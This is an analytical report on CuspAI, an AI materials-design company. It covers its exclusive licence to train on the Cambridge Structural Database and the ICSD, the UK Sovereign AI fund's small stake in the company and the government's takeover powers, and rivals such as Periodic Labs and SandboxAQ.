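The brightness of the spots depends on where the atoms sit inside that unit. Each spot is a sum of waves from all the atoms:

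F = Σ f × exp[2πi(hx + ky + lz)]

Here f is how strongly an atom scatters X-rays; x, y and z give the atom's position; and the whole numbers h, k and l label the spot. The detector measures only the size of F, not its phase, which is how far each wave is shifted relative to the others, so the software can't calculate the positions directly. It finds trial phases, draws a map of the electrons and places atoms on the peaks. Then it moves the atoms until the calculated spots match the measured ones to within a few per cent.

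The crystallographer usually deposits the result before publishing a paper. About 90% of CCDC's deposits come through an eight-step web form, according to CCDC's *Scientific Data Preservation Policy*. Depositors can run a standard error check. The software also compares the repeating unit with those already in the CSD, which can reveal that a chemist has accidentally crystallised a known compound. CCDC keeps the file private until publication. If no paper appears within a year, it may publish the structure itself, unless the depositor asks for more time. Editors then add chemical and bibliographic details. Organic and metal-organic structures go into the CSD, and inorganic ones go to the ICSD.

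More than half a million authors from over 110 countries have contributed to the CSD, according to CSA Trust's *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cambridge Structural Database* (2026). Up to a third of CCDC's deposits come from China.

Curation misses some errors. Reeves-McLaren (2026), in *A century of structures*, checked 464 ICSD entries from 1913 to 1929 and found that most were sound. A few had the wrong basic arrangement of atoms, such as one that gives beryllium oxide the structure of table salt. The comments already contain corrections, but in a form that software can't use. CCDC has also been investigating CSD entries that a preprint linked to a paper mill, a business that produces fake research papers. As of one update, it had cleared 39 structures and found 36 whose measurements were almost identical to those of an entry with a different formula. Another 556, a tiny share of the database,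 were unresolved.

### What a model can learn from measurements

Calculations can supply far more structures than laboratories can, but calculated structures contain DFT's errors. The most common version of DFT overestimates the dimensions of inorganic crystals by about 1% in each direction, or 3% in volume, while a good measurement is much more accurate.

Measured entries also record disorder. If terbium and samarium share a position equally, the entry lists half an atom of each. A model trained on such entries could learn when two metals are likely to mix. Failure to predict this mixing led to many of the disputed "new" compounds from GNoME and the A-Lab. To benefit, CuspAI would need a generator that can handle shared positions. Many crystal generators can't, and their developers discard the disordered entries.

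For organic crystals, the main benefit of the CSD is that it records how molecules packed together in crystals that chemists actually obtained. The same molecule can often pack in several ways whose energies differ by only about 0.02 eV per molecule. UMA's average error on molecular crystals is about 0.001 eV per atom, or 0.04 eV for a molecule of 40 atoms. Some of that error cancels when comparing two packings of the same molecule, but the calculation may still give the wrong one.

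Neither database can replace DFT for training a potential, because a measured structure doesn't include the energy and forces for each arrangement of its atoms. It also usually doesn't include the property a customer wants, such as how much carbon dioxide a MOF absorbs from humid air. The rights should therefore help CuspAI most in proposing realistic structures and much less in predicting how well they will work.

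### How exclusive the rights are

The day after the launch, FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD data provide the basis for a new global AI initiative* (2026) described the ICSD as "one of the scientific data sources" for the Foundry and did not mention exclusivity. CCDC is also a founding member, but its standard licence does not name CuspAI. The word "exclusive" therefore comes only from CuspAI. The company is unlikely to have invented the exclusivity, because its release names both database owners as partners. However, the parties to an exclusive licence can limit it to one industry, one kind of model or a few years.

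CCDC's standard terms have become stricter. In March 2025, customers with a full paid licence could use the CSD for "the training of algorithms and models", according to CCDC's *Can I redistribute data from the CSD?*. By August 2026, CCDC barred academic and commercial customers from training AI on its curated data without its express agreement. The change is consistent with an exclusive CuspAI deal, but there is no evidence that the deal caused it. CCDC also restricts how customers can use the data in chatbot prompts, which suggests it is worried more broadly about data leaking into AI systems.

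A university group can still ask CCDC for permission to train a model, but whether CCDC can grant it depends on its contract with CuspAI. A group that wants only MOFs may not need to ask, because CCDC has released a collection of them under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial research. Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so a later deal can't take the collection back from people who already have it.

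The position of academics is less clear for the ICSD. FIZ Karlsruhe's *General Terms and Conditions* (2021) limited a campus to 20,000 downloaded records and banned text mining except where the law requires FIZ Karlsruhe to allow it. A 2019 European Union directive lets research organisations mine databases for scientific research if they have lawful access, and a contract can't remove that right. It is not settled how far this right covers training a generative model. FIZ Karlsruhe's *ICSD Products* page also lists a separate licence for data-mining projects, usually for one year, with named users and a single named project. The page doesn't mention AI training or an exception for CuspAI.

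How long CuspAI's rights last is not public, but even short-lived rights could have a lasting effect. CCDC's ordinary customers must delete its data within 14 days of their licence ending, though they can keep results that nobody could trace back to the data or use in its place. If CuspAI may keep its trained models on similar terms, those models would go out of date slowly, because the ICSD grew by only about 2% between October 2025 and April 2026.

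The industries the deal covers are also secret. Drug companies are among the CSD's main users, and CuspAI would gain little from stopping them from training models to predict how a pill crystallises. A deal limited to materials design would probably be cheaper and give CuspAI nearly everything it needs.

Anyone can still look up and download individual structures from either database for free, but CCDC's *Access Structures Terms of Use* bans systematic downloading and automated access, which prevents a company from assembling a training set one entry at a time. That rule dates from 2022 or earlier, before CuspAI existed.

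Other organisations distribute parts of the same data. The US agency NIST has its own edition of the ICSD with more than 210,000 entries. A database for identifying powders includes 542,265 entries from CCDC and 104,327 from FIZ Karlsruhe, according to ICDD's *2026 Product Summary*. CuspAI has not said whether its rights affect these editions.

CCDC's standard terms make the details of each customer's order confidential, which may be one reason the terms of its deal with CuspAI haven't been published. If CuspAI's contract has a similar clause, neither side could publish the terms without the other's agreement.

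CuspAI's arrangement with Wiley is weaker, because the company has "licensed access" to materials science content from Wiley and other publishers but does not claim exclusivity. Journal articles contain recipes and measured properties that the structure databases mostly lack, so they could help plan syntheses. But Wiley has been selling AI developers access to its content since 2024, so a competitor could probably buy something similar.

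### A fee for the curators, or a privilege for one company

The best argument for the deal is that somebody has to pay for curation. CCDC doesn't charge scientists to deposit structures or look them up. It covers the cost with subscriptions, must reinvest any surplus, and aims to keep enough in reserve for at least six months. FIZ Karlsruhe receives public money, but basic financing is only about 39% of its income, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

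AI training could threaten those subscriptions, because a company might pay for one licence, train a model on the whole database, and then sell answers to customers who would otherwise have subscribed. FIZ Karlsruhe's *Support* lists a yearly price of €5,840 for an industrial site. If CuspAI paid a hypothetical €1 million a year, that would equal the revenue from about 171 such customers. A single AI customer is also easier to supervise than hundreds. CCDC can already inspect its customers' records, and a special contract could require CuspAI to test whether its models reproduce entries from the database.

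This is a better argument for charging AI companies than for selling to only one. Suppose five companies would each pay £200,000 for the same rights. An exclusive deal makes financial sense only if CuspAI pays more than £1 million, and even then the other four companies can't train on the data. Selling to one company also makes the owner more dependent on that company's survival.

The objection on principle is that scientists deposited their structures for everyone's use. Many had little choice, since journals commonly require a deposit before they publish a new crystal structure. Taxpayers funded much of the work. When authors deposit a structure, they accept that CCDC will add it to the CSD, but few depositors in the 1990s could have expected one company to get special rights to train AI on it. Exclusive data also make research harder to check. CCDC lets its customers publish data from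 up to 100 entries in a paper without permission, so a scientist who trained a model on the whole CSD would need permission to release the training set.

The owners have a stronger legal claim to the collection than to any single structure. The positions of atoms in a crystal are facts, which copyright doesn't generally protect. But British and European law separately protects databases whose makers have invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. CCDC owns the copyright and database rights in the CSD system, according to PSDS's *Memo of Understanding*, a notice for British academic users. Depositors can still use the facts they measured and can generally put their own data in an open archive as well, but they can't hand over the compiled and corrected CSD.

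CCDC's charitable status does not rule out a deal with a company, but British charities must serve the public, and any private benefit has to be incidental to that purpose. Its trustees could argue that CuspAI's money pays for a free archive. That argument would be more convincing if the exclusive rights were short-term and let academics train their own models.

The Protein Data Bank, by contrast, lets anyone use its structures for any purpose, and Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its protein-structure model, on them. *Announcing a New Beta MCP Server* (2026) describes a tool that RCSB PDB, the archive's American branch, released in October 2026 to connect AI agents directly to the archive. Public grants cover much of the cost of keeping the archive open, however, and CCDC would need similar funding to do the same. FIZ Karlsruhe already has one open database, zbMATH Open, which covers mathematics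 and is free to use.

Crystallographers do not appear to have publicly protested CuspAI's rights, but the disagreement over access to crystal databases is much older. In 2003, Armel Le Bail and other crystallographers started the Crystallography Open Database (COD) as a free alternative to the subscription databases.

### What competitors can still use

| Collection | Approximate size | Contents | Access |
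|---|---|---|---|
| CSD | 1.4 million structures | Measured organic and metal-organic crystals | Subscription, AI training only by agreement |
| ICSD | 335,000 structures | Inorganic crystals, about 90% measured | Subscription |
| COD | Over 500,000 structures | Measured crystals of all these kinds | Free for any use |
| Materials Project | 200,000 materials | Computed inorganic crystals | Free, mostly including commercial use |
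| Meta's OMat24 | Over 100 million calculations | Computed inorganic crystals | Free, including commercial use |
| Meta's OMC25 | 27 million calculations | Computed molecular crystals | Free, including commercial use |

The sizes are not directly comparable. Meta's calculations include many snapshots of the same crystal as its atoms move. The 27 million in OMC25, for example, come from about 230,000 computer-generated crystals of some 50,000 molecules. These calculations are excellent for training a potential, but they don't show which crystals a chemist can make. Measured collections also shrink when researchers clean them. One project started with nearly a million entries from the COD, the ICSD and a third database, and had 72,589 unique inorganic structures left after removing duplicates, disordered crystals and other unsuitable entries.

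The COD is the closest substitute. The CSD and the measured part of the ICSD together have about 3.4 times as many entries. In many kinds of machine learning, error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data:

error ∝ N^(−β)

If β is between 0.1 and 0.3, a plausible range, 3.4 times as much data would reduce the error by 12% to 31%. That would be a useful but not overwhelming advantage. Better curation could increase it, and duplicates would reduce it.

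For inorganic crystals, competitors need the ICSD less than its reputation suggests, because anyone can train on computed versions of many of the same structures. The Materials Project built much of its collection by running DFT on ICSD entries. Microsoft trained MatterGen on open computed data, and Meta trained UMA on DFT calculations. CuspAI's exclusive rights came too late to prevent either model, but they could still help CuspAI with disordered compounds, which the computed collections represent badly.

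CuspAI's advantage is probably greatest for MOFs and organic crystals, where the CSD is much larger than any open collection of measurements. This helps its earlier work on carbon capture and PFAS more than its newer work on chip wiring. The CSD could still help with chip wiring, because many of the chemicals that carry metals onto a wafer as vapour are metal-organic compounds, and a model trained on the CSD might suggest new ones.

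CuspAI could measure the advantage of the licensed databases by training the same generator once on them and once on the COD, then asking a laboratory to make a sample of the materials each version generates. It has not published such a comparison.

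## November 2025 to August 2026: why the UK government bought a stake

The British government published its *AI for Science Strategy* (2025), a plan for scientific data and computing, on 20 November, eight months before CuspAI announced its exclusive database rights. The government wants Britain to develop leading AI systems for research, including laboratories that run themselves, and to keep its science strong while AI changes how scientists work. It set aside up to £137 million for this, compared with the £334 million CuspAI later raised in a single round. The government's money comes from £2 billion of planned AI spending between 2026 and 2030.

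Materials science is one of five priority fields, along with engineering biology, fusion energy, medical research and quantum technologies. But the first "mission" was drug discovery. For materials, the government mostly promised data and equipment. It would expand a project with the Henry Royce Institute, now a Foundry laboratory, to collect materials data in a form that AI developers can use. UKRI, the main public research funder, would run three to five pilots to capture information that scientists rarely publish and the crystal databases lack, such as failed experiments.

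The government mentioned CuspAI once, in a list of four home-grown start-ups that "could be a profound source of UK influence and economic growth". It made no commitment to the company, but said its Sovereign AI Unit would prioritise supporting AI companies in this area.

The strategy also credits AlphaFold's success to the open Protein Data Bank, and argues that materials science has no AlphaFold because it has no equivalent database. The Cambridge Structural Database is arguably the closest equivalent for organic and metal-organic crystals. By August 2026 the government owned shares in a company that says it has an exclusive licence to train AI on that database. The licence may make those shares more valuable, but it could also hinder the university groups that the strategy was meant to help.

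### Time on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU). It opened to universities and industry in July 2025, and start-ups gained access when the Sovereign AI fund launched, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. A start-up can receive up to 1 million GPU hours, equivalent to using the whole machine for about a week.

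That would be useful to CuspAI. At the speed the Adelaide group reported, a full allocation could screen 5,000 MOFs four times with Meta's Open DAC 2025 model, and probably more on Isambard-AI's newer chips.

The government's investment makes CuspAI eligible for this computing time, but the fund's announcement does not include an allocation. CuspAI was also not among the six start-ups that the government named in April as recipients. It has benefited indirectly from public computing time, which Gábor Csányi's group at Cambridge used to develop MACE, the machine-learned potential that CuspAI has adapted for kUPS. CuspAI's competitors can use MACE too.

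### A venture fund inside the government

The Sovereign AI Unit was already making grants in 2025. It launched its investment fund on 16 April 2026 with £500 million, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. By December, Sovereign AI gave the fund's size as more than £600 million. It's unclear how much of the fund is for buying shares. The April announcement mentions £282 million for research and development support. If that comes out of the original £500 million, at most £218 million was left to invest, enough for 21 investments of £10 million each.

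Professional investors run the fund. Its chair, James Wise, is a partner at the venture firm Balderton Capital, and Joséphine Kant, who leads its investments, previously worked at Google and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* (2026). The managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, spent a decade as an investor and was a general partner at LocalGlobe and Latitude, according to Sovereign AI. Both firms are part of Phoenix Court, which had already invested in CuspAI, though some overlap is likely in a small industry. Sovereign AI's announcement does not name the people who decided on the CuspAI investment.

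Reports disagree about how much the fund usually invests. Some give £5 million to £10 million, and 150sec reported at the launch that the fund's website offered up to £20 million. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, published on 27 April, gives "around £1-10 million", and the fund's website now gives the same range. The range is a guide to typical investments, and the government added that every company's circumstances would differ.

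The fund looks for technical merit, commercial potential and relevance to British priorities, one of which is AI for science. Wise said companies "must have the potential to be a huge commercial success", according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). A company counts as anchored in the UK if any one of its founders, leadership, operating headquarters or a large proportion of its staff is there, according to the UK government's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips*. CuspAI has its headquarters in Cambridge, so it would still pass if most of its future employees worked in California, Amsterdam and Singapore.

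Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* describes the other support companies can receive. The last column below is an estimate of how CuspAI might use it.

| Support | Terms | Likely use to CuspAI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Up to 1 million GPU hours | Training models and simulating candidates |
| Visas | Decisions within one working day, with the first 10 free | Hiring researchers for Cambridge |
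| Datasets and laboratories | Grants for shared datasets and autonomous laboratories | Synthesis and testing |
| Government contracts | Up to £100 million in total, with suppliers keeping their intellectual property | Little so far, because the first contracts are for health, defence, efficient computing and safe AI agents |

The grants address CuspAI's hardest problem, turning designs into physical products, more directly than a few million pounds of extra capital would. But they fund projects that other British start-ups can also use, and the first round of grants has closed.

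Before CuspAI, the fund had bought shares in three companies. The first was Callosum, which makes software for running AI across different kinds of chip. The second was Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo and now wants to build AI that learns from its own experience. The third was Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs with AI. CuspAI must have been the fourth, because on 30 July the government described the chip designer OLIX as the fifth.

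### How large the stake might be

Neither Sovereign AI nor CuspAI has disclosed how much the fund invested in the $450 million round. The government says it withholds such figures because they are commercially sensitive. At the exchange rate that converts the round to £334 million, CuspAI's $2.6 billion valuation was about £1.9 billion.

| If Sovereign AI invested | Share of the round | Share of the company |
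|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| £10 million | 3% | 0.5% |
| £20 million | 6% | 1% |

The middle row shows the top of the usual range, so half a per cent is a reasonable upper estimate of the government's stake. The government may have made an exception and invested more, but even the £20 million offered on the early website would have bought only about 1%.

Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said CuspAI would help "tackle some of the biggest challenges facing the UK and the world", TNW reported. In its August article on the investment, Sovereign AI named more specific hopes, including better batteries, chips and carbon capture, and removing PFAS from water. It prefaced these with "If successful" and cited no laboratory-tested material. Kant said the fund's job was to make sure companies like CuspAI could "scale from here, not despite being in the UK, but because of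 it".

The official reason for buying a stake was mostly about where CuspAI grows. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) says that successful British technology companies have too often had to raise money abroad. CuspAI's round does little to change that, because both lead investors are American and the British state probably supplied 3% of the money or less.

### What half a per cent can secure

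Sovereign AI hopes its investments will reassure others that officials have examined a company and want it to succeed. Its *Investment beyond the cash* (2026) cites a programme run by Innovate UK, a public innovation agency, in which £100 million of grants preceded £1.25 billion of private investment. That is £12.50 for every public pound, but it doesn't show how much of the private investment the grants caused. Good companies attract both grants and private money, so some of the £1.25 billion would have arrived anyway.

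The signal can't have mattered much to CuspAI's main backers, because most of the money was lined up by mid-June and Kleiner Perkins and Bezos Expeditions had little need for a British official's opinion of a chemistry start-up. The signal may help CuspAI win customers later, particularly public bodies and defence companies. Dina (2026) reported in *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper* that Callosum, the fund's first investment, raised $100 million in August. That is consistent with a useful signal, though one company is weak evidence.

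The information that comes with a stake could be worth more. Venture investors often receive regular accounts and progress reports, so officials might learn how many of CuspAI's candidate materials work in the laboratory, which outsiders can't find out. That would help them decide whether to fund autonomous laboratories or open crystal data. However, start-ups often reserve detailed reports for their larger shareholders, and Sovereign AI has not said what it will receive.

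A 0.5% stake gives the government very little formal power. Under British company law, shareholders need 5% of the votes to make the directors call a meeting and more than 25% to block a change to the company's constitution. Investors in a funding round often get extra veto rights, but they usually need a majority among themselves to use them, and £10 million would be only 3% of this round. Most venture-backed companies have a "drag-along" clause, which lets a large majority of shareholders force the rest to join a sale. If an American company offered $10 billion for CuspAI, Sovereign AI would probably have to sell and would make a good profit. A similar stake in DeepMind would not have prevented Google from buying it in 2014.

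The government can obtain stronger rights, as it did in 2020 when it put $500 million into the bankrupt satellite company OneWeb and took a special share, with rights that included national-security controls over the network. Sovereign AI says it invests on market terms, which suggests it has no special share in CuspAI, although the terms of the deal are not public.

### Powers over a foreign takeover

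The UK government's power to stop a sale comes from the National Security and Investment Act 2021 and doesn't depend on owning shares. The act took effect in January 2022. In 17 sensitive areas of the economy, a buyer had to notify the government before raising its stake above 25%, and again at 50% and 75%. A sale that needs approval is legally void without it. Ministers can also examine deals that didn't require notification, generally for up to five years after completion, and can block them or attach conditions.

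The original 17 areas included both artificial intelligence and advanced materials, but CuspAI may not fit clearly into either. The AI definition covered only certain uses, such as identifying people or objects, advanced robotics and cybersecurity. Advanced materials is the better fit because its definition covered developing certain semiconductors, alloys and other listed materials, though CuspAI's lawyers could dispute whether proposing a material on a computer counts as developing it. Ministers could examine a sale whether or not CuspAI fell within one of these areas. Investors in the $450 million round bought about 17% of the company in total, so no new investor could have crossed the 25% threshold through this purchase alone.

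Ministers have used the act against deals involving far smaller businesses than CuspAI. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A month later they blocked a Hong Kong company from buying Pulsic, a Bristol maker of chip-design software. The Manchester case shows that the act can cover licences to use an invention as well as share purchases. If CuspAI found a valuable chip material, a foreign buyer might be more interested in the patent than in the company.

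But the act only covers risks to national security. Ministers can't use it just to keep the jobs and profits in Cambridge, and an American buyer would worry them less than a Chinese one. It also wouldn't stop CuspAI from gradually moving its research abroad, since it could hire its next 200 scientists in California without anyone buying a share. The government would have to persuade CuspAI to stay by making Britain a good place to work, which is the purpose of the visas and supercomputer time.

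### Two other governments

A month before CuspAI's announcement, the US Commerce Department awarded SandboxAQ $500 million to research new materials for the chip industry, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Definitive Agreement with SandboxAQ*. SandboxAQ's approach is similar to CuspAI's. The award is larger than CuspAI's entire $450 million round and about 37 times as large as a £10 million investment.

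| | Britain and CuspAI | United States and SandboxAQ |
|---|---|---|
| Public money | Undisclosed, typically £1 million to £10 million | $500 million |
| Form | Purchase of shares | Research award, with shares in return |
| Research targets | None announced | PFAS-free chemicals for chipmaking, catalysts, magnets without rare earths, and batteries for backup power |
| Manufacturing | No announced condition | SandboxAQ is to work with American manufacturers |

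The US government's stake in SandboxAQ carries no vote, according to *SandboxAQ Announces Agreement With US Department of Commerce* (2026) by Skadden, the company's law firm. The Commerce Department influences the work through the award, which lists what SandboxAQ must look for. The department will also receive royalties when industrial partners license the resulting formulas, according to Quantum Computing Report's *SandboxAQ Secures $500 Million CHIPS Act R&D Award*. Those royalties could bring in money even if the shares did badly.

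Fixed targets also let the public judge the result. In five years, anyone will be able to check whether SandboxAQ has found a rare-earth-free magnet that works in a chipmaking machine. It will be harder to say whether Britain's investment in CuspAI has succeeded, because a rise in the share price wouldn't show that the company had found a useful material or that it had stayed in Britain because of the government. The American approach has its own risk, because officials chose the four problems and some may have no good solution. Researchers have spent decades looking for a strong magnet without rare earths.

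The Dutch state investor Invest-NL took part in the same CuspAI round as Sovereign AI, DIGIT reported. The amount Invest-NL invested and its reasons are not public, but CuspAI already had Dutch ties through the Foundry's laboratories and Welling, a professor in Amsterdam. Singapore also has an interest, through Temasek and A*STAR. All three governments would presumably like the next laboratory or research team to be in their own country. CuspAI can take money from each without promising any of them that it will stay, and competition between them may improve their offers.

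### A company that could already raise money

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, makes the best-known case for public stakes. She argues that governments pay for much of the risky early research behind new industries and should get a share of the profits. *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet*, by the London law firm Travers Smith, describes how this would work. The government would invest early, keep its shares when venture capital firms invest, and rely on a few big successes to cover its losses on the rest.

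CuspAI is at the wrong stage for this model. Suppose one investment in ten succeeds and the others return nothing. The fund then breaks even only if each success returns ten times the money invested. Ignoring later dilution, a start-up valued at £20 million when the fund invests would have to reach £200 million, and CuspAI would have to reach £19 billion. Companies at CuspAI's stage fail less often than very young ones, so the fund may need a smaller multiple from it. But £10 million invested at the September 2025 valuation would have bought about 2.6% of the company, five times as much as in July 2026.

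The government's Sovereign AI fund has also joined other large funding rounds. The Stack's *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab* reported that it had joined a $2.1 billion round for Isomorphic Labs, whose owner could easily have paid for the whole round itself. In November 2026 the fund invested in the chip designer Fractile in a round worth more than £500 million, at a valuation above £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). A £10 million investment would have bought less than 0.2% of Fractile. Sovereign AI says it usually invests early, where its money can make more difference.

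Research on public venture capital partly supports the fund's approach. In a 2015 paper, the economists James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann compared companies across many countries. Those with both government-backed and private venture investors raised more money than those with private investors alone. They were also more likely to be sold or list on the stock market, and much of that effect came from the extra money. Public funds therefore don't generally seem to push out private ones. The finding is harder to apply to CuspAI, because a stake of £10 million or less makes little difference to a £334 million round.

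Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School is more sceptical. His *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009) describes many public venture programmes that failed through bad design or political interference, and recommends that governments let private investors guide their choices. Sovereign AI follows that advice by investing alongside private investors on the same terms. This protects taxpayers from paying a price that no private investor would accept, but it also draws the fund towards companies that private investors already like, which need public money least.

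Sam Beckett, then the acting civil service head of the business department, raised a more basic objection to the OneWeb investment. Beckett warned that the government could lose all its money and asked for a written instruction from the minister before going ahead. The CuspAI stake is far smaller, so a total loss would matter much less, but the money could still be used in other ways. The government contributed £8 million to OpenBind, a project measuring how drugs attach to proteins. A similar sum could pay for an open collection of MOF experiments, including failures, for CuspAI and all its competitors to use. One advantage of shares over a grant is that the government can sell them later.

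The strongest financial argument for the investment rests on the tax from jobs kept in Britain, more than on the share price. Someone in Britain earning £100,000 a year generates about £46,000 in income tax and national insurance, including the employer's part. If public support kept 100 such jobs in Cambridge that would otherwise have gone abroad, the Treasury would recover £10 million in a little over two years. It would gain no extra tax if those people would have stayed anyway or found similar jobs elsewhere in Britain. Michael Gaffney, the fund's spokesman, told EMEA Finance that it would make a return for the Treasury, but the fund has not published a way of measuring how many jobs its support keeps in the country.

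It also isn't obvious who will check. The day after CuspAI's announcement, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged the technology department, which had launched the fund, with the business department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, warned that the departments inheriting the technology department's responsibilities "may lack capacity to give them the attention they need" (Civil Service World, *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, 2026). Her warning was about the whole reorganisation, not CuspAI. By November, the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade were announcing the fund's investments together.

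## July to December 2026: rival companies and results since the launch

CuspAI has published little about its work since the Foundry's launch. A web search on 6 December 2026 found no new members, research papers, laboratory openings or test results announced after August, though recent pages can take months to appear in searches. Most of the summer's coverage repeated the launch release. Three days after the launch, Asia Electronics Industry's *AI Materials Foundry to Power Faster R&D Breakthrough* described Kemira's 20 PFAS materials as "validated candidates for further testing". Kemira's head of research, Sampo Lahtinen, called them "viable candidates" on the CuspAI website in late August, but neither he nor the article gave any measurements.

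Twenty weeks is a short time in this field. Design work alone took six months in the Kemira project, so at that pace a search that began in Singapore in July would finish its design work in January 2027. It is unclear how much work had begun at the launch, because A*STAR's announcement mentions a "first discovery project" and later "several projects" in chips, carbon capture and batteries, which may include the agency's work with other companies.

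Kemira and CuspAI have had longer to test Kemira's candidates, which they moved into development and testing in May. The companies might hold back a good result until they had filed for a patent and would have little reason to publicise a bad one, so the lack of news is consistent with either.

### Periodic Labs

Periodic Labs, in Menlo Park, California, has similar ambitions to CuspAI's but built its own laboratory. Liam Fedus, a former OpenAI vice-president who helped create ChatGPT, founded the company in 2025 with Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led DeepMind's work on GNoME. Its main goal is a high-temperature superconductor, and its first laboratory makes powders, according to *Periodic Labs*, a profile from the investor-run site Contrary Research.

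A superconductor carries current without resistance, but every confirmed one has to be kept very cold or under enormous pressure. Some copper oxides superconduct above 77 kelvin (−196 °C), which is warm enough for liquid nitrogen to cool them. Physicists still don't agree on why, so no calculation can reliably rank new candidates of that kind. For CuspAI's MOFs, researchers know which energies to calculate, even if the results contain errors.

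In a podcast interview reported in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Fedus made a broader case for owning a laboratory. AI improved quickly at programming partly because software can test whether code works. It had no such check for materials, and the published record is a poor substitute because two groups can run the same experiment and reach different conclusions, papers leave out important details, and hardly anyone publishes failures. Fedus argued that even a superintelligent system that had read everything would need experiments to choose between the explanations that fit the evidence. The criticism about unpublished failures also applies to CuspAI's licensed crystal databases, which contain very little about failed syntheses.

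Periodic tries to record the hypothesis behind each experiment, what the scientists did and what happened. It first asked them to wear cameras in the laboratory, which they disliked, so it switched to voice recordings and uploaded notebooks. Even a small laboratory soon produced more data than the staff could interpret.

In September 2026 the company released Periodic Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters that interprets X-ray diffraction patterns. According to 机器之心, Periodic trained it further on data from its own laboratory and reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark Periodic had built. The A-Lab went wrong when interpreting such patterns. A good test for Neon would be the A-Lab's compound of lead, antimony and tin, because X-rays can hardly show whether its metals are ordered. Neon should answer that the pattern can't settle the question, since a model that always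 named one structure would repeat the A-Lab's mistake.

Periodic's $300 million seed round was ten times the size of CuspAI's. Andreessen Horowitz led it, and Nvidia and Jeff Bezos took part, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised on the deal. In 2026 Periodic was in talks to raise at least $500 million at a $7.5 billion valuation, up from $1.3 billion, according to gentic.news, citing *Forbes*. If that valuation included the new money, $500 million would buy about 7% of Periodic, while CuspAI's investors paid $450 million for about 17% of CuspAI. Bezos and Nvidia have invested in both companies, so their support is not evidence that either company's approach to laboratories is better.

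### Larger and smaller rivals

| Company | Main work | Funding | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CuspAI | Materials designed for customers | $450 million, July 2026 | $2.6 billion |
| Periodic Labs | Superconductors and other materials | $300 million, September 2025 | $1.3 billion, with later talks at $7.5 billion |
| Lila Sciences | Drugs, chemicals and materials | About $350 million, autumn 2025 | Over $1.3 billion |
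| SandboxAQ | Materials, drugs, navigation and cybersecurity | $500 million US award, June 2026 | $5.75 billion, April 2025 |
| Prometheus | AI for engineering and manufacturing | $6.2 billion, reported in 2025 | $41 billion, reported in July 2026 |

The valuations are a poor guide to how much each company spends on materials research. The Star described Bezos's Prometheus as a $41 billion company, which is nearly 16 times CuspAI's valuation, but Prometheus aims to improve how companies design and build things as varied as computers, cars and spacecraft. SandboxAQ, which Alphabet spun off in 2022, is searching for chip materials with American government funding, but it also has several other businesses. Lila Sciences, in Massachusetts, is closer to Periodic in method because it runs its own automated laboratories, but much of its work is in biology.

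Google DeepMind doesn't need to raise money for its materials work. In December 2025 it agreed with the British government to open an automated materials laboratory in the UK during 2026. Its Gemini models would direct robots that make and measure hundreds of materials a day, with superconductors among the main targets. The A-Lab averaged about 21 recipes a day over its 17-day run, so even 200 a day would be nearly ten times as fast. The work had apparently not begun by late July, when The Star reported that DeepMind would start on materials discovery soon. If the laboratory and the government's investment in CuspAI both go ahead as planned, the government will be a small shareholder in CuspAI and a partner of one of its strongest competitors.

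Orbital Industries, formerly Orbital Materials, is much smaller but may be closer to customers. Fortune (2026) reported that it had 50 employees when it raised $50 million in May 2026, and that it planned to spend part of the money on wider commercial deployment of its first two products. Both are for data centres, where Nvidia's Geetika Gupta also sees demand for new materials, particularly for cooling. Because Orbital develops its own products, it can decide what to test and sell without waiting for a partner, but it has to pay for that work itself. A commercial product is stronger evidence of usefulness than a list of candidate materials. To show that AI contributed, however, Orbital would have to compare its products with existing ones and identify how much of any improvement came from a newly designed material.

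### One laboratory or many

CuspAI argues that a network avoids "the physical constraints of a single isolated laboratory" (quoted in Cozier, 2026, *CuspAI's ‘AI Materials Foundry’ aims to fix materials discovery bottleneck*). Whether a network is faster depends on how many separate searches there are.

Suppose a search needs ten rounds of experiments, each designed using the results of the last, and each round takes three days of laboratory work. A company with its own laboratory could finish in 30 days. At an outside laboratory, shipping, queues and paperwork might add three weeks to each round, bringing the total to 240 days. Using 14 more laboratories wouldn't help much, because each round can't start until the previous one has ended. But if the company had 15 unrelated searches and its own laboratory could run only one at a time, it would need 450 days, while 15 outside laboratories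 working in parallel would still need 240.

This suits both companies' plans fairly well. Periodic has one main goal and will probably need many quick rounds of experiments to reach it. CuspAI has dozens of partners that want different materials, although any one of them might get its material sooner from a company with its own laboratory.

A single laboratory also makes it easier to compare materials. A measurement includes random error, which changes each time, and an offset, which affects everything a laboratory measures. If two candidates are each measured n times, the typical error in the difference between them is

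same laboratory: √(2σ²/n)

different laboratories: √(2σ²/n + 2b²)

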